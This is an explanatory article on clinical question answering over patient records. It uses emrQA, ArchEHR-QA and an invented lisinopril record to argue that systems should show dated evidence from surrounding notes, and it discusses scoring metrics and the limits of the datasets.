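# Answer Evidence in Clinical Question Answering: Why Systems That Read Patient Records May Need to Show the Surrounding Notes

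## Patient records, the questions asked of them and how answers are scored

Clinical question answering is the use of software to answer questions about one patient's medical record. A doctor admitting a patient to the hospital may want to know which drugs the patient takes for high blood pressure, or when they last had a heart scan. The answer is somewhere in notes and tables that many people have written over several years, and until recently the doctor had to search for it by hand. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of institutions where clinicians instead type the question into a chat window inside the record system, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write text) writes the reply.

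A system that answers questions from patient records can return a short answer, such as "yes" or "20 mg", or the lines of the notes that support it. *emrQA* (Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues, 2018), a large dataset of questions about patient notes, uses those lines as its answers. Whether that was the right choice depends partly on how clinicians write records and partly on how researchers score answers.

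### What a record holds

An electronic health record combines free text with structured data, which sit in fields and tables. *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7* (2026), the standard data set for exchanging records across the United States, is fairly representative of the structured part. A medication has fields for the drug, dose, dose unit, route and instructions. A laboratory result has a value, a unit, a reference range and the date and time the specimen was collected. A diagnosis can have dates of onset and resolution. Other fields record who wrote an entry, that person's role and when they wrote it.

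The free text consists mostly of notes, and the same standard distinguishes eight types. Four of them come up again and again in research on question answering:

- A history and physical sums up current and past conditions at the start of an episode of care, such as a hospital admission.
- A progress note describes the patient's state at one point during a stay or a course of visits.
- A consultation note comes from a clinician whom a colleague has asked for an opinion.
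- A discharge summary recounts a whole hospital stay, and its author writes it when the patient leaves.

The remaining types cover emergency care, operations, minor procedures and referrals. Both nurses and doctors write the notes. In intensive care, nurses typically write a summary of each shift and the responsible physician dictates the discharge summary, according to PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2024), a review of 47 papers, puts the unstructured share of record data at roughly 80%, counting medical images as well as text.

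This way of working spreads a single fact over many places. Suppose a doctor raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug on the third day of a hospital stay. The new dose appears in the order, the nurses' record of drugs given, that day's progress note, the discharge summary and, perhaps a year later, the history and physical for the next admission. The old dose remains in every earlier entry. Clinicians also copy text from earlier notes into new ones (copy-forward), so an old fact can appear under a new date. Cahoon and colleagues add that one note may mix findings from present and past visits, which makes it hard to tell when an observation was made.

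Bardhan and colleagues point out that tables and notes can contradict each other. Occasionally, a single report contradicts itself. According to the documentation of MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, clinicians produce heart-ultrasound reports from templates and sometimes fail to delete the wrong line. A report can then list both mild and severe pulmonary hypertension.

Patient records can also be long. The 68 Stanford patients whose records Cahoon and colleagues used had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319. The answers to the 508 questions in their benchmark each depend on a median of five separate facts.

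### Questions about one patient

*Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2018) separates patient-specific questions from questions about medical knowledge. "Does she smoke?" is patient-specific, so a system has to find the answer in that patient's record. "What is the drug of choice for condition x?" is about medical knowledge, and a system can answer it from journal abstracts and guidelines without knowing who the patient is. Clinical question answering over records deals with patient-specific questions.

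The distinction affects how far anyone can check an answer. A medical fact usually appears in many independent publications, so a system can give weight to the consensus among them. Bardhan and colleagues note that this technique does not work for a patient's record. Raghavan and colleagues expect the evidence for a given fact to sit in one small part of the record, and Pampari and colleagues write of "little to no redundancy in facts". This can be true even with the duplicated text that Cahoon and colleagues describe, because five notes that give the same dose count as only one observation if each author copied the previous note.

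Raghavan and colleagues began with 976 questions from physicians at US Veterans hospitals, of which 46 concerned colonoscopies and 25 echocardiograms. They then had eleven medical students write 5,696 questions about 71 patient records. Many of the questions the team analyzed were about time, such as when something happened, how long it lasted, or what the "current" or "last" value was. Even questions phrased as yes/no tend to call for more than a yes or no. The team observed that a physician who asks whether a patient had a colonoscopy may also want to know when and where it took place and what the findings were.

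### How a system produces an answer

Systems usually answer questions about structured data by translating each question into a database query and running it. For notes, there are broadly two other methods.

An extraction system marks a span of text in the note and returns it word for word. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) popularized this format with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a segment of the accompanying passage. Early work on patient records used the same format, according to a short history of the field in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026). An extraction system can pick the wrong span, or one that a later note has overturned, but it cannot return words that nobody wrote. It also cannot merge a dose from March with a change from June into one statement, and can at best return both spans.

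In generation, a language model reads the notes and writes the answer in its own words. It can combine entries from different dates, spell out abbreviations and explain a procedure to a patient. It can also produce an unsupported claim, meaning a statement that the record contradicts or does not contain.

A retrieval step may come before either method. A language model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and processing a long record takes a lot of computation even when it fits. Cahoon and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what the model reads. The simplest is to load the most recent notes up to a limit, which drops the oldest. Keyword retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the question, so a search for "heart attack" may miss a note that uses only the abbreviation "MI" (myocardial infarction). Dense retrieval converts the question and the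 passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the passages by similarity to the question. In agentic retrieval, the model runs its own searches, reads the results and may search again.

Across the nine models in that comparison, dense retrieval recovered at least as many clinician-verified facts as loading recent notes did, while the models processed 69% less text on average. Agentic retrieval did no better than dense retrieval. However, dense retrieval can leave out relevant passages. In this setup it passed on 50 documents, or about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 65 of the 68 patients had more text than that. A model cannot use a passage it never receives, and readers cannot tell from a fluent answer that something is missing.

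### What the user sees

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes ArchEHR-QA, a dataset of 134 questions from a public health forum, each paired with hospital notes on a similar case. In one pair, someone asks why surgeons operated on their 59-year-old father. Sentence 1 of the numbered note excerpt records his transfer for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm of the aorta, the body's main artery. Sentence 2 records the immediate operation, with a tube graft, and sentence 3 mentions two cardiac arrests. The annotators labeled sentences 1 and 2 essential to the answer, sentence 3 supplementary and the rest not relevant.

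| Output | What the user would see |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "A ruptured aortic aneurysm" |
| Answer evidence alone | Sentences 1 and 2 as the clinician wrote them, including the date of the transfer |
| Answer with evidence | A short explanation that the aorta had ruptured and needed a graft, with the number of the supporting sentence after each statement |

Evidence grounding means identifying which parts of the record support an answer. According to Yurt and colleagues, the 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition split the work into stages in which systems rewrite the patient's question as a clinician would put it, select the evidence, write the answer, and link each sentence of the answer to the note.

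A citation does not guarantee that a statement is right. Soni and Demner-Fushman print a system's answer to the aneurysm question. Its last sentence, which cites sentence 3 of the note, says the surgery was an attempt to save the man's life after he had two cardiac arrests during the operation. But arrests during the operation cannot have been the reason for starting it. A reader who can see sentence 3 has a chance of noticing this error. The clinician's own answer includes remarks about how dangerous a rupture is, which have no citation because they come from medical knowledge and not from the note.

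### Scoring an answer

Researchers score a system by comparing its output with a reference that experts prepared. Suppose the correct evidence consists of five sentences in a note, and a system picks four sentences, three of which are correct. The system has three true positives (correct picks), one false positive (a wrong pick) and two false negatives (correct sentences it missed).

Precision is the share of the system's picks that are correct:

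Precision = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

Recall is the share of the correct sentences that the system found:

Recall = 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, which helps prevent a system from scoring well by returning every sentence. A system that returned all the sentences of a 25-sentence note would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 5/25 = 0.20 and its F1 only 0.33. Exact match, a stricter measure, is the percentage of questions for which the output is identical to the reference, so the system in the example gets no credit for this question.

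Papers compute precision, recall and F1 over different units. Bardhan and colleagues use tokens, which suits extracted spans. Soni and Demner-Fushman count cited sentences, and Cahoon and colleagues count facts. An F1 of 0.67 in one of these papers is therefore not comparable with 0.67 in another. Token scoring has a particular weakness for clinical answers because it can give partial credit for a wrong dose. If the correct answer is "20 mg" and the system returns "40 mg", the dose is doubled, but one token of two matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

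F1 can be combined across cases in two ways. A macro score is the mean of the F1 scores for each case. A micro score is the F1 calculated from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives over all cases, so cases with more evidence weigh more. Soni and Demner-Fushman use the micro score over essential sentences as their main measure of evidence.

The reference labels depend on judgment. When clinicians reviewed the sentence labels in ArchEHR-QA, they agreed with 77%, and a second reviewer then agreed with 85% of the clinicians' labels. The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary. Small differences between systems scored against these labels probably mean little.

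A system can score low on precision without making things up. In tests by Cahoon and colleagues, precision ranged from 0.17 to 0.63, but when they checked the answers to 50 sampled queries against the full records, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the chart. The models had mostly added true details that the reference answer left out.

These measures also count every item equally, which is a more serious limitation when facts change. In the worked example, the system missed two sentences, and its F1 would be 0.67 even if one of them recorded that the doctor had stopped the drug.

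### Where the notes come from

Privacy law makes real notes hard to share, so most of the research relies on two sources of de-identified notes, which omit names and other identifying details. One began at i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a center in Boston that ran from 2004 to 2014 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The center released notes for a series of competitions in which teams built software to find, for example, each patient's smoking status. Harvard Medical School later took over the collections under the name n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges, where NLP stands for natural language processing). Pampari and colleagues built emrQA on the i2b2 notes.

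n2c2's *Data Sets* lists mainly discharge summaries. The 2006, 2008 and 2009 collections contain only these, with 889, 1,237 and 1,243 summaries respectively. The 2010 collection added progress reports from Pittsburgh. The 2014 collection is the most useful for following patients over time, with 1,304 records of 296 patients, or between four and five each on average. Its compilers chose these records to study how coronary artery disease progresses in people with diabetes.

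The other source is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also in Boston. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released data on 38,597 adult intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012, with laboratory values, medication orders and vital signs as well as notes. The notes table has more than two million rows, each with a category, a date and a flag showing whether a physician has identified the note as an error. The two sources overlap slightly, since a 2018 n2c2 collection includes 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

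MIMIC-III covers short periods in detail. Its adult patients had 49,785 hospital admissions, about 1.3 each, with a median stay of just under seven days, so the database covers a single stay for most of them. A newer release, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), has more admissions per patient but fewer kinds of note. It contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, along with 2.3 million radiology reports, but no progress or nursing notes.

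De-identification also affects the evidence of when events happened. In MIMIC-III's structured data, the curators shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the order of events and the gaps between them, but places the stays between the years 2100 and 2200. In MIMIC-IV-Note, they replaced each identifier in the text with three underscores. Dates count as identifiers under US health-privacy rules, so a discharge summary that once gave the day a patient started a drug may now have a blank there, and a system has to infer from the rest of the narrative which dose came last.

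## The argument for showing evidence when a clinical answer can change

Missing dates are a problem because the same question about a patient can have different answers at different times. Pampari and colleagues used this in 2018 to justify using lines from the notes as emrQA's answers. They call these lines "answer evidence" instead of answers. Each is the whole line in which an i2b2 annotator marked the relevant fact.

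emrQA gives the example question "Is the patient's hypertension controlled?" Hypertension, or high blood pressure, is controlled when treatment keeps the pressure within a target range. This can change during treatment, so a "yes" that was right in spring may be wrong by autumn. emrQA therefore answers with several lines from notes of different dates, such as "Hypertension-borderline today".

That line contains two reasons for showing evidence. "Borderline" fits neither yes nor no, so a yes/no answer would lose information even if the patient's blood pressure never changed again. "Today" limits the statement to the day of the visit. Pampari and colleagues cite context as their reason for returning lines at all, and change over time as their reason for returning several.

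A reader also needs the date of the note to know what "today" means. One of emrQA's sample questions is "What is her current dose of iron?", and the evidence is an undated line giving 325 mg by mouth three times a day. Pampari and colleagues list it as an example of incomplete context. A reader can confirm that somebody recorded 325 mg but cannot tell whether the dose is current.

For questions that seek something specific, such as a dose, emrQA still gives a short answer, along with the line it comes from. Of its question templates (questions with a blank for the drug or disease), 62.7% ask for an attribute of this kind. For questions like the one about hypertension, it gives lines from the notes instead of a short answer.

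### What the cited review supports

Pampari and colleagues cite a literature review to support their point that context matters. *What can natural language processing do for clinical decision support?* (Demner-Fushman, Chapman and McDonald, 2009) surveyed software that uses the free text of records to help people make care decisions.

Some of that software exists largely to recover context. Demner-Fushman and colleagues describe Topaz, a system that searches emergency department reports for 55 conditions relevant to acute lower respiratory illness. For each condition, it must determine whether the condition is present or absent, whether the patient or someone else has it, and whether it is historical, recent or hypothetical. If a system returned only the word "pneumonia", a reader couldn't tell whether the report mentions it because the patient has it, because an X-ray ruled it out, because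 the patient's father died of it, or because the doctor explained which symptoms to watch for at home.

Software can work out much of this automatically. Topaz agreed with physicians at a weighted kappa of 0.85 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Another tool, HiTEx, separated family history from the patient's own history with 96% precision and 93% recall in a test on 350 sentences. These scores are good, but someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it is one of the errors.

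The review gives less support to returning lines in place of an answer. When Demner-Fushman and colleagues discuss question answering, they mostly mean questions about medical knowledge, and their goal is short action items backed by strong evidence. They report that the features physicians most want include specific bottom-line recommendations and the rationale. In 2009, clinicians answered questions about a particular patient by browsing or searching the record by hand, and the review suggests that summaries and visual displays could help. Its discussion of question answering does not compare short answers with whole lines. The 2018 argument therefore depends on its own reasoning, which Pampari and colleagues set out in only a few sentences.

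### Supported, current and complete

A patient record can be thought of as a set of dated statements, so an answer depends on both the question and a time. *MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026), a proposal for organizing records so that language models can use them, likewise ties a clinical answer to the facts that apply "to one patient at one time".

The answer that a patient's record justifies can change over time. For example, the answer to a question about a patient's hypertension may be "no" in March and "yes" in June. If a system gives only the answer, without saying when it applied, the reader will naturally assume that it applies now.

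Three properties then need separate names:

- An answer is **supported** if some passage in the record states or implies it.
- An answer is **current** if no later entry in the record overturns it.
- Evidence is **complete** if it leaves out no entry that would change the answer.

A system can show that an answer is supported by producing one passage for the reader to compare with it. Whether the answer is still current depends on every later entry in the record, because a line from March contains no information about what happened in June. To confirm that the answer is current, the reader has to look through the later entries or trust that the system did so properly. Completeness is similar, because it depends on what the system left out.

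Evidence can be complete even if it is a single line. Suppose a doctor stopped a drug last week and nobody has changed the prescription since. The line that records the stop is complete evidence that the patient is off the drug, because no other entry would change the answer. But a reader who sees only that line cannot tell that it is complete, because it would look the same if another doctor had restarted the drug yesterday.

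All three properties concern the record, not the patient. If a patient stops taking a drug without telling a clinician, the answer "20 mg" can be supported, current and backed by complete evidence but still be false.

### A drug that someone stopped

The following record is invented. Lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug in a class called ACE inhibitors, which can cause a dry cough.

| Date | Entry |
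|---|---|
| March 4 | Clinic note: "Start lisinopril 10 mg daily." |
| May 2 | Clinic note: "BP still high. Increase lisinopril to 20 mg daily." |
| May 9 | Medication list: "Lisinopril 20 mg daily" |
| August 18 | Clinic note: "Dry cough. Stop ACE inhibitor." |

Nobody updated the medication list in August. On October 1, a doctor who has never met the patient asks the system what dose of lisinopril the patient takes. The right answer is none, but the system answers "20 mg".

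If the system returns only an answer, the doctor sees a plausible dose of a common drug and cannot tell from the screen whether the model made it up.

If the system also cites the medication list of May 9, the doctor can confirm that the dose is in the record. If the system had answered "40 mg" with the same citation, the mismatch would be obvious. The list is also nearly five months old, so a careful doctor might look for something newer. However, many people take the same dose of a blood-pressure drug for years, so the cited line alone doesn't show whether the dose has changed.

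If the system returns all four entries in date order, the doctor sees that lisinopril was started, increased and then stopped, and can reject the answer. The doctor also learns about the cough. Even a correct answer of "none" would have left out the cough if given alone, and a doctor who did not know about it might prescribe lisinopril again.

Copy-forward, the practice of pasting old text into new notes, makes the case harder. Suppose someone pastes the May medication list into a new note on September 3. The 20 mg dose now has a later date than the stop. A system that relies on the newest mention will wrongly answer "20 mg" and cite a line only four weeks old, which looks more convincing than the May list. If the system shows the dated entries in order, the doctor sees a stop followed by a dose. The doctor still can't tell whether a colleague restarted the drug or copied the list, but can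 see the conflict and ask the patient.

### Counting the errors a reader can catch

To see how much each display could help, suppose a system answers 100 questions. Of these answers, 94 are right, 2 are unsupported, and 4 rest on lines that later entries have superseded. Suppose also that the reader carefully reads everything on the screen and consults nothing else.

| Display | Unsupported answers caught | Superseded answers caught | Errors left among accepted answers |
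|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 100 (6.0%) |
| One cited line | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 98 (4.1%) |
| Dated series, always complete | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 94 |
| Dated series that lacks the overturning entry for one of the 4 superseded answers | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 95 (1.1%) |

More generally, let u be the number of unsupported answers and s the number of superseded ones. Let r be the share of the superseded answers for which the series includes the entry that overturns them. Then:

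Errors caught with one cited line = u

Errors caught with a dated series = u + r × s

The series catches r × s more errors than a single citation. If the answers rarely go out of date, s is small and a single citation catches most of the errors. For instance, with 4 unsupported answers and 2 superseded ones, a single citation would catch 4 of the 6 errors and the series could add at most 2.

r is probably lower than a system's general success at finding relevant notes would suggest. Only wrong answers count toward r, and systems often give a superseded answer because they missed the entry that supersedes it. A model that had read the August note would usually have answered "none". A series built from the notes the model read can expose an error only when the model read the decisive entry and misjudged it. To expose the other errors, the system would need to search separately for later changes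 after drafting an answer.

### Facts that do not change

One objection is that many facts in a record are stable. Pampari and colleagues give an example from a 1998 record, which includes an operation on August 31, 1996, in which surgeons replaced the root of the patient's aorta with a homograft (donated human tissue). Later events can't change the date of that operation, so a reader who wants the date needs at most one line of the record, to check that the system copied it correctly.

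But the question for this example is "When did the patient last receive a homograft replacement?", and a second operation would change the answer. So whether an answer is stable depends on the wording of the question as well as on the fact.

Another question about the same note is whether the patient has ever had an abnormal BMI (body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height). The note gives a BMI of 33.4, which is in the obese range, so the answer will remain "yes" whatever the patient weighs later. A "no" would hold only until the next abnormal measurement. It would also be hard to support with any single line, because it is a claim about all the measurements in the record.

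The record of a past event can still change, because clinicians make mistakes and correct them. Nakajima never overwrites an entry. Each correction is a new entry that points to the old one and either amends or retracts it, and software follows these links to determine which version is current. But in an ordinary hospital record, the correction may be a sentence in a later note with no link to the error.

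Stable facts are therefore an exception to the 2018 argument, but probably not a large one. emrQA's question templates came mainly from the questions of physicians and other medical experts. The most frequent kinds concern test results (11%), the drugs a patient takes for a problem (9%) and whether the patient has a problem (8%). New results, prescriptions and diagnoses can change the answers to all of these.

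### The cost of reading

Clinicians already have too much text to read. *Automated methods for the summarization of electronic health records* describes concern that very large records overload clinicians and lead to delays and errors of omission. A system that answered every question with a page of excerpts would make the overload worse.

The reading that evidence adds should be compared with the work a clinician would otherwise do to check the answer. In emrQA, a piece of evidence averages 18.7 tokens and a note averages 3,825. Ten pieces come to about 187 tokens, roughly 5% of an average note. Without them, a doctor who wants to know whether "20 mg" is the current dose has to search the notes, possibly hundreds of them.

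A more serious worry is that people will stop reading the series. In the invented counts, an attentive reader catches 5 errors with the dated series that has one missing entry, and 2 with one cited line. Suppose readers always look at a single line but look at a series for only a fraction p of the answers. They then catch 5p errors on average with the series, which is fewer than 2 when p is below 0.4. The series is therefore worse than the single line if readers skip it more than 60% of the time. Experiments would have to measure whether clinicians skip that much, but a display could easily encourage it. If the first nine series a doctor reads only confirm the date of an operation or the patient's blood type, the doctor may well skip the tenth.

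### Evidence that misleads

Genuine lines from a record can still mislead if the system chooses them badly. In the lisinopril record, the first three entries all name the drug and a dose. The fourth, from August, calls the drug an "ACE inhibitor" and gives no dose. A search that ranks entries by their similarity to the question may well return the first three and leave out the fourth. The doctor would then see the dose rise from 10 mg to 20 mg and stay there, which would make a wrong answer look well established.

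Nakajima gives similar cases. A laboratory result may share no words with the drug whose safety it affects. A diagnosis that a clinician has retracted still matches a query about it very well.

Bare answers have the same problem, because the system would have taken its "20 mg" from the same three lines. But a doctor who distrusts bare answers may open the chart and find the August note, while a doctor who has just read three consistent lines may see no need to. If doctors fully checked half of the 100 bare answers against the chart, they would catch about 3 of the 6 errors on average, which is more than they would catch by reading only a single cited line. That is a weak case for bare answers, since the doctors would be doing the searching that the system was supposed to spare them, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding any citation is an improvement.

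A partial remedy is for the system to report what it left out. Nakajima calls the goal "bounded context completeness". In this design, rules based on medical knowledge link related entries, such as a kidney test and a drug that the kidneys clear. When a user asks a question, the software follows these links and replaces amended entries with their current versions. It then returns every entry it can reach that the user has permission to see. If a length limit forces it to drop some entries, it has to list the ones it dropped.

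Nakajima built a working version of the design and showed that it is feasible by running it on the records of 1,135 synthetic patients. Nakajima did not test whether language models make fewer errors with the resulting evidence, or whether patients benefit.

The guarantee is also limited by the rules. If no rule connects "ACE inhibitor" with lisinopril, the software cannot use that connection to find the August note. It may then omit the note without listing it, because the list covers only entries that the software found and dropped. Nakajima states that completeness here is relative to the declared rules, not clinical reality. Even if a system correctly reports that it searched all notes up to September 30 and left out six matches, it may have failed to recognize other relevant notes.

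### Matching the evidence to the question

These objections all count against showing the same amount of evidence every time. They don't rule out giving a short answer with more evidence the more ways the answer could have changed. Pampari and colleagues did something similar when they supplied both a short answer and a line from the notes for specific questions, and several lines for a changing condition.

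| Question | What could overturn the answer | Evidence to show |
|---|---|---|
| On what date was the 1996 operation? | A correction to the record | One dated line |
| Has the patient ever had an abnormal BMI? (answer: yes) | A correction to the record | One dated measurement |
| Has the patient ever had an abnormal BMI? (answer: no) | Any abnormal measurement | The number of measurements found and the period searched |
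| What dose of lisinopril does the patient take? | A new dose, a stop or a restart | The latest change, plus any later entry that conflicts with it |
| Is the patient's hypertension controlled? | New readings or a change of treatment | Dated readings over several months, with changes of treatment |

If the record contains the copied list, a good display for the lisinopril question might be: "None. Stopped August 18 because of dry cough. A medication list in the September 3 note still shows 20 mg. Notes searched through September 30." Each statement would link to its source. The March and May entries would be one click away, since they no longer affect the answer.

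This approach requires the system to classify whether a question's answer can change, and it can get this wrong. Treating a current dose as a fixed fact is the more serious error, because the doctor gets one line from May and no sign that anything happened in August. If the system treats the date of an operation as changeable, the doctor only has to read a few unnecessary lines. When the question's wording is ambiguous, the safer default is to search for later changes and show any that turn up.

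## What the whole-line answers of the emrQA dataset contain and miss

The case for showing dated lines from several notes needs support from a dataset that contains such lines. Pampari and colleagues built emrQA with a program that turned annotations from earlier i2b2 competitions into questions and answers, because they considered it impractical to have clinicians read long records and mark the evidence for each question. The evidence in emrQA therefore depends on what the i2b2 annotators had marked, mostly for purposes unrelated to change over time.

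### From a question to a line

Pampari and colleagues started with about 6,700 questions, nearly all from the Veterans physicians and the medical students described earlier. Another 15 came from an observational study of physicians. The students' questions probably underrepresent comparisons between visits because, according to Raghavan and colleagues, their annotation software could display only one note at a time.

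One of the collected questions was "What is the dosage of insulin?" Pampari and colleagues use it to show how the program works:

1. Software finds the medical term "insulin" and replaces it with a blank, which gives the template "What is the dosage of |medication|?" This step produced roughly 2,000 rough templates, which experts corrected and reduced to 680.
2. A physician writes a logical form for the template, meaning a symbolic version that a program can match against annotations. Here it is MedicationEvent(|medication|)[dosage=x], or "find this drug and return its dosage". Differently worded templates can share a logical form, so the 680 templates have only 94 between them.
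3. The program looks for annotations that fit. In the example, an i2b2 annotator has marked "nitroglycerin" in a note as a drug and "40 mg" as its dose. The program fills in the blank to make a new question, "What is the dosage of nitroglycerin?"
4. The program stores "40 mg" as the short answer and the whole line around it, "Nitroglycerin 40 mg daily, evening", as the answer evidence.

The line is more useful than the bare answer because it also includes how often and when the patient takes the drug. But the program selected it because it contained the annotation, not because anyone had judged it to be sufficient evidence. A physician vetted the overall process, which is much less work than checking hundreds of thousands of lines.

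The annotations also limit which changes the program can find. According to *An annotation and modeling schema for prescription regimens*, the 2009 medication annotations have six fields: the drug's name, dose, route, frequency, duration and reason. No field records whether a doctor stopped the drug or replaced it with another. A line about stopping a drug can enter emrQA only if it contains something else the annotators marked.

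Only 53% of emrQA's question types have answers. For the rest, such as "How much does the patient smoke?", the annotations contained no answer, so the dataset has only the question and its logical form.

### One note for most patients

The 2018 version of emrQA contains 455,837 question-answer pairs from 2,425 notes. It has five subsets, each built from a different i2b2 collection. The documentation that Pampari and colleagues published with their code gives the number of notes per patient.

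| Subset | Question-answer pairs | Notes, as counted in 2018 | Notes per patient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 255,908 | 261 | 1 | Annotated line |
| Relations | 141,243 | 425 | 1 | One or more annotated lines |
| Heart disease | 30,731 | 119 | 4 or 5 | One or more annotated lines |
| Obesity | 23,437 | 1,118 | 1 | The whole note |
| Smoking | 4,518 | 502 | 1 | The whole note |

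Only the heart disease subset follows patients over several dates, and it supplies 6.7% of the pairs. Later in 2018, Pampari and colleagues expanded emrQA to 1,957,835 pairs without adding notes. The heart disease subset's share then fell to 2.5%.

Each patient in the medication subset has a single note, although the diagram that accompanies the nitroglycerin example shows a patient with records from 2013, 2014 and 2015. A discharge summary can recount changes during one hospital stay, such as a switch of antibiotics. It cannot show what another doctor did three months later, so the medication subset has no equivalent of the lisinopril example.

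Even within one note, the medication subset can miss part of the evidence. It has no coreference annotations, which mark different mentions of the same thing, such as a drug's brand name in one line and its generic name in another. Without them, Pampari and colleagues could not combine all the valid answers to a question. In a sample they checked by hand, 6% of questions had other possible answers that emrQA left out for this reason.

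The relations subset does have coreference annotations, but the 2010 annotators of its source data recorded relations only within a sentence, according to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*. If a clinician mentions a cough in one sentence and writes in the next that a drug was stopped because of it, no annotation directly connects the cough to the drug.

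The heart disease subset is much closer to what was argued for in 2018. Its notes are in date order, and most of its annotations place a risk factor before, during or after the date of the note, according to *Identification and Progression of Heart Disease Risk Factors in Diabetic Patients*. Pampari and colleagues used 521 records from the collection. At four or five per patient, that suggests the 119 "notes" in the table are patients, each with several notes.

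The emrQA program joins each patient's notes into one long text before it looks for answers. For each answer, the published file gives the evidence line, its line number, the short answer and the type of answer, but it has no date field. A user has to trace the line back to the original note to find out when a clinician wrote it, which makes even the heart disease subset an awkward source of longitudinal evidence.

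Of emrQA's subsets, obesity and smoking are the furthest from the argument that systems may need to show the notes around an answer. Their annotators sorted whole notes into categories and marked no lines, so emrQA's answer to "Is the patient currently Obese?" is only "Yes", even though that answer can change. If the whole note is treated as the evidence, the reader still has to search it.

### What several lines usually mean

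Pampari and colleagues report that 33% of emrQA's questions have more than one piece of evidence, ranging from 2 to 61 pieces per question. The average over all questions is 1.5, so a question with more than one piece typically has two or three.

This 33% counts questions with several pieces of evidence, which need not come from several dates. If the percentage refers to the pairs in the table, the heart disease subset can account for at most 6.7 of the 33 percentage points. At least four-fifths of the questions with several pieces of evidence would then concern patients with only one note. Some of these answers are lists, as with the question "Medications Record?", where the evidence is every medication in the record.

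To see what kinds of reasoning the questions require, Pampari and colleagues took 35 notes and labeled three random questions from each. The categories overlap:

| Category | Questions out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete context | 30 | 28.6% |
| Several sentences needed | 25 | 23.8% |
| Temporal reasoning | 19 | 18.1% |
| Arithmetic | 14 | 13.3% |

With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 27% for temporal reasoning and from 21% to 38% for incomplete context. These ranges should be somewhat wider because questions from the same note tend to resemble each other.

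The temporal category is also broader than questions about change. Its example is a question about the result of an abnormal blood sugar test on 2115-12-14, and the evidence is a line with the date 12/14/2115 and the result. A system has to recognize the same date in two formats, but it doesn't have to check whether anything happened afterward. The 18.1% therefore probably overestimates how often a question in the sample depends on comparing entries from different times.

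The figure for incomplete context is more damaging to the case for whole-line answers, because Pampari and colleagues chose them to preserve context. They found the context incomplete for more than a quarter of the sampled questions, including the one about the iron dose.

### The scores from 2018

Pampari and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the evidence. They trained DrQA, a neural network that was then among the best on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. On emrQA, DrQA scored 59.2% on exact match and 60.6 out of 100 on F1, compared with 69.5% and 78.8 on SQuAD.

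The two exact match figures measure different things because Pampari and colleagues relaxed the usual rule to suit their longer evidence. They gave credit if the model's output contained emrQA's short answer or, when there was no short answer, if the output fell within 20 characters of the correct line. For questions with several pieces of evidence, they considered the model's ten best guesses and averaged the scores over the number of correct answers. They note that the original definitions would have produced far lower scores.

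Under the relaxed rule, a model could return just "40 mg daily" for the nitroglycerin question and receive full credit. The score mostly shows whether the model found the right place in the note, and shows little about whether it returned the surrounding words.

DrQA did worst on the questions most relevant to changing facts. Its exact match was below 16% for logical forms that involved time or arithmetic. Most of these questions came from the heart disease subset, where the model had to search several joined notes, so the length of the text may explain part of the difficulty. DrQA reached 55.3% on questions about the date a patient stopped taking a drug, which need only one attribute of one event. These results are for a small network from 2018 and do not indicate what current language models can do.

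### The 2020 audit

Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, examined the quality of emrQA's answer lines. They sampled 50 question-answer pairs from each of the medication and relations subsets. Two experts scored each answer from 1 (irrelevant or incorrect) to 5 (perfect) and marked what they considered the right answer in the note, for comparison with emrQA's.

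| Measure | Medications | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality score, out of 5 | 3.92 | 4.75 |
| Exact match with human answers | 26% | 92% |
| F1 against human answers | 74.7 | 95.4 |

The 26% understates the quality of the medication answers. Their average score is close to 4 on the experts' scale, and a 4 means that the answer has the key parts but is missing a few others or has a few irrelevant extras. Exact match gives no credit to such an answer.

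The two subsets differ mainly because of how the i2b2 files store the notes. In the medication collection, many sentences continue onto the next line. emrQA takes the whole line that contains the annotation, so an answer may consist of the end of one sentence and the start of another.

In one example, the question is whether the patient has ever been on Flagyl, an antibiotic. Yue and colleagues give the correct answer as "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl". emrQA's line omits "Clindamycin was changed to" and includes the irrelevant "By discharge, the patient was afebrile" (free of fever).

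The omission matters little for the question as worded, because the line still shows that the patient received Flagyl, and nothing later can change that. But the missing words record that Flagyl replaced another drug. A doctor who saw only emrQA's line would not learn this and might think that the patient was taking both. A question about clindamycin would presumably lead to the previous line, which shows that someone changed the drug but ends before naming the new one.

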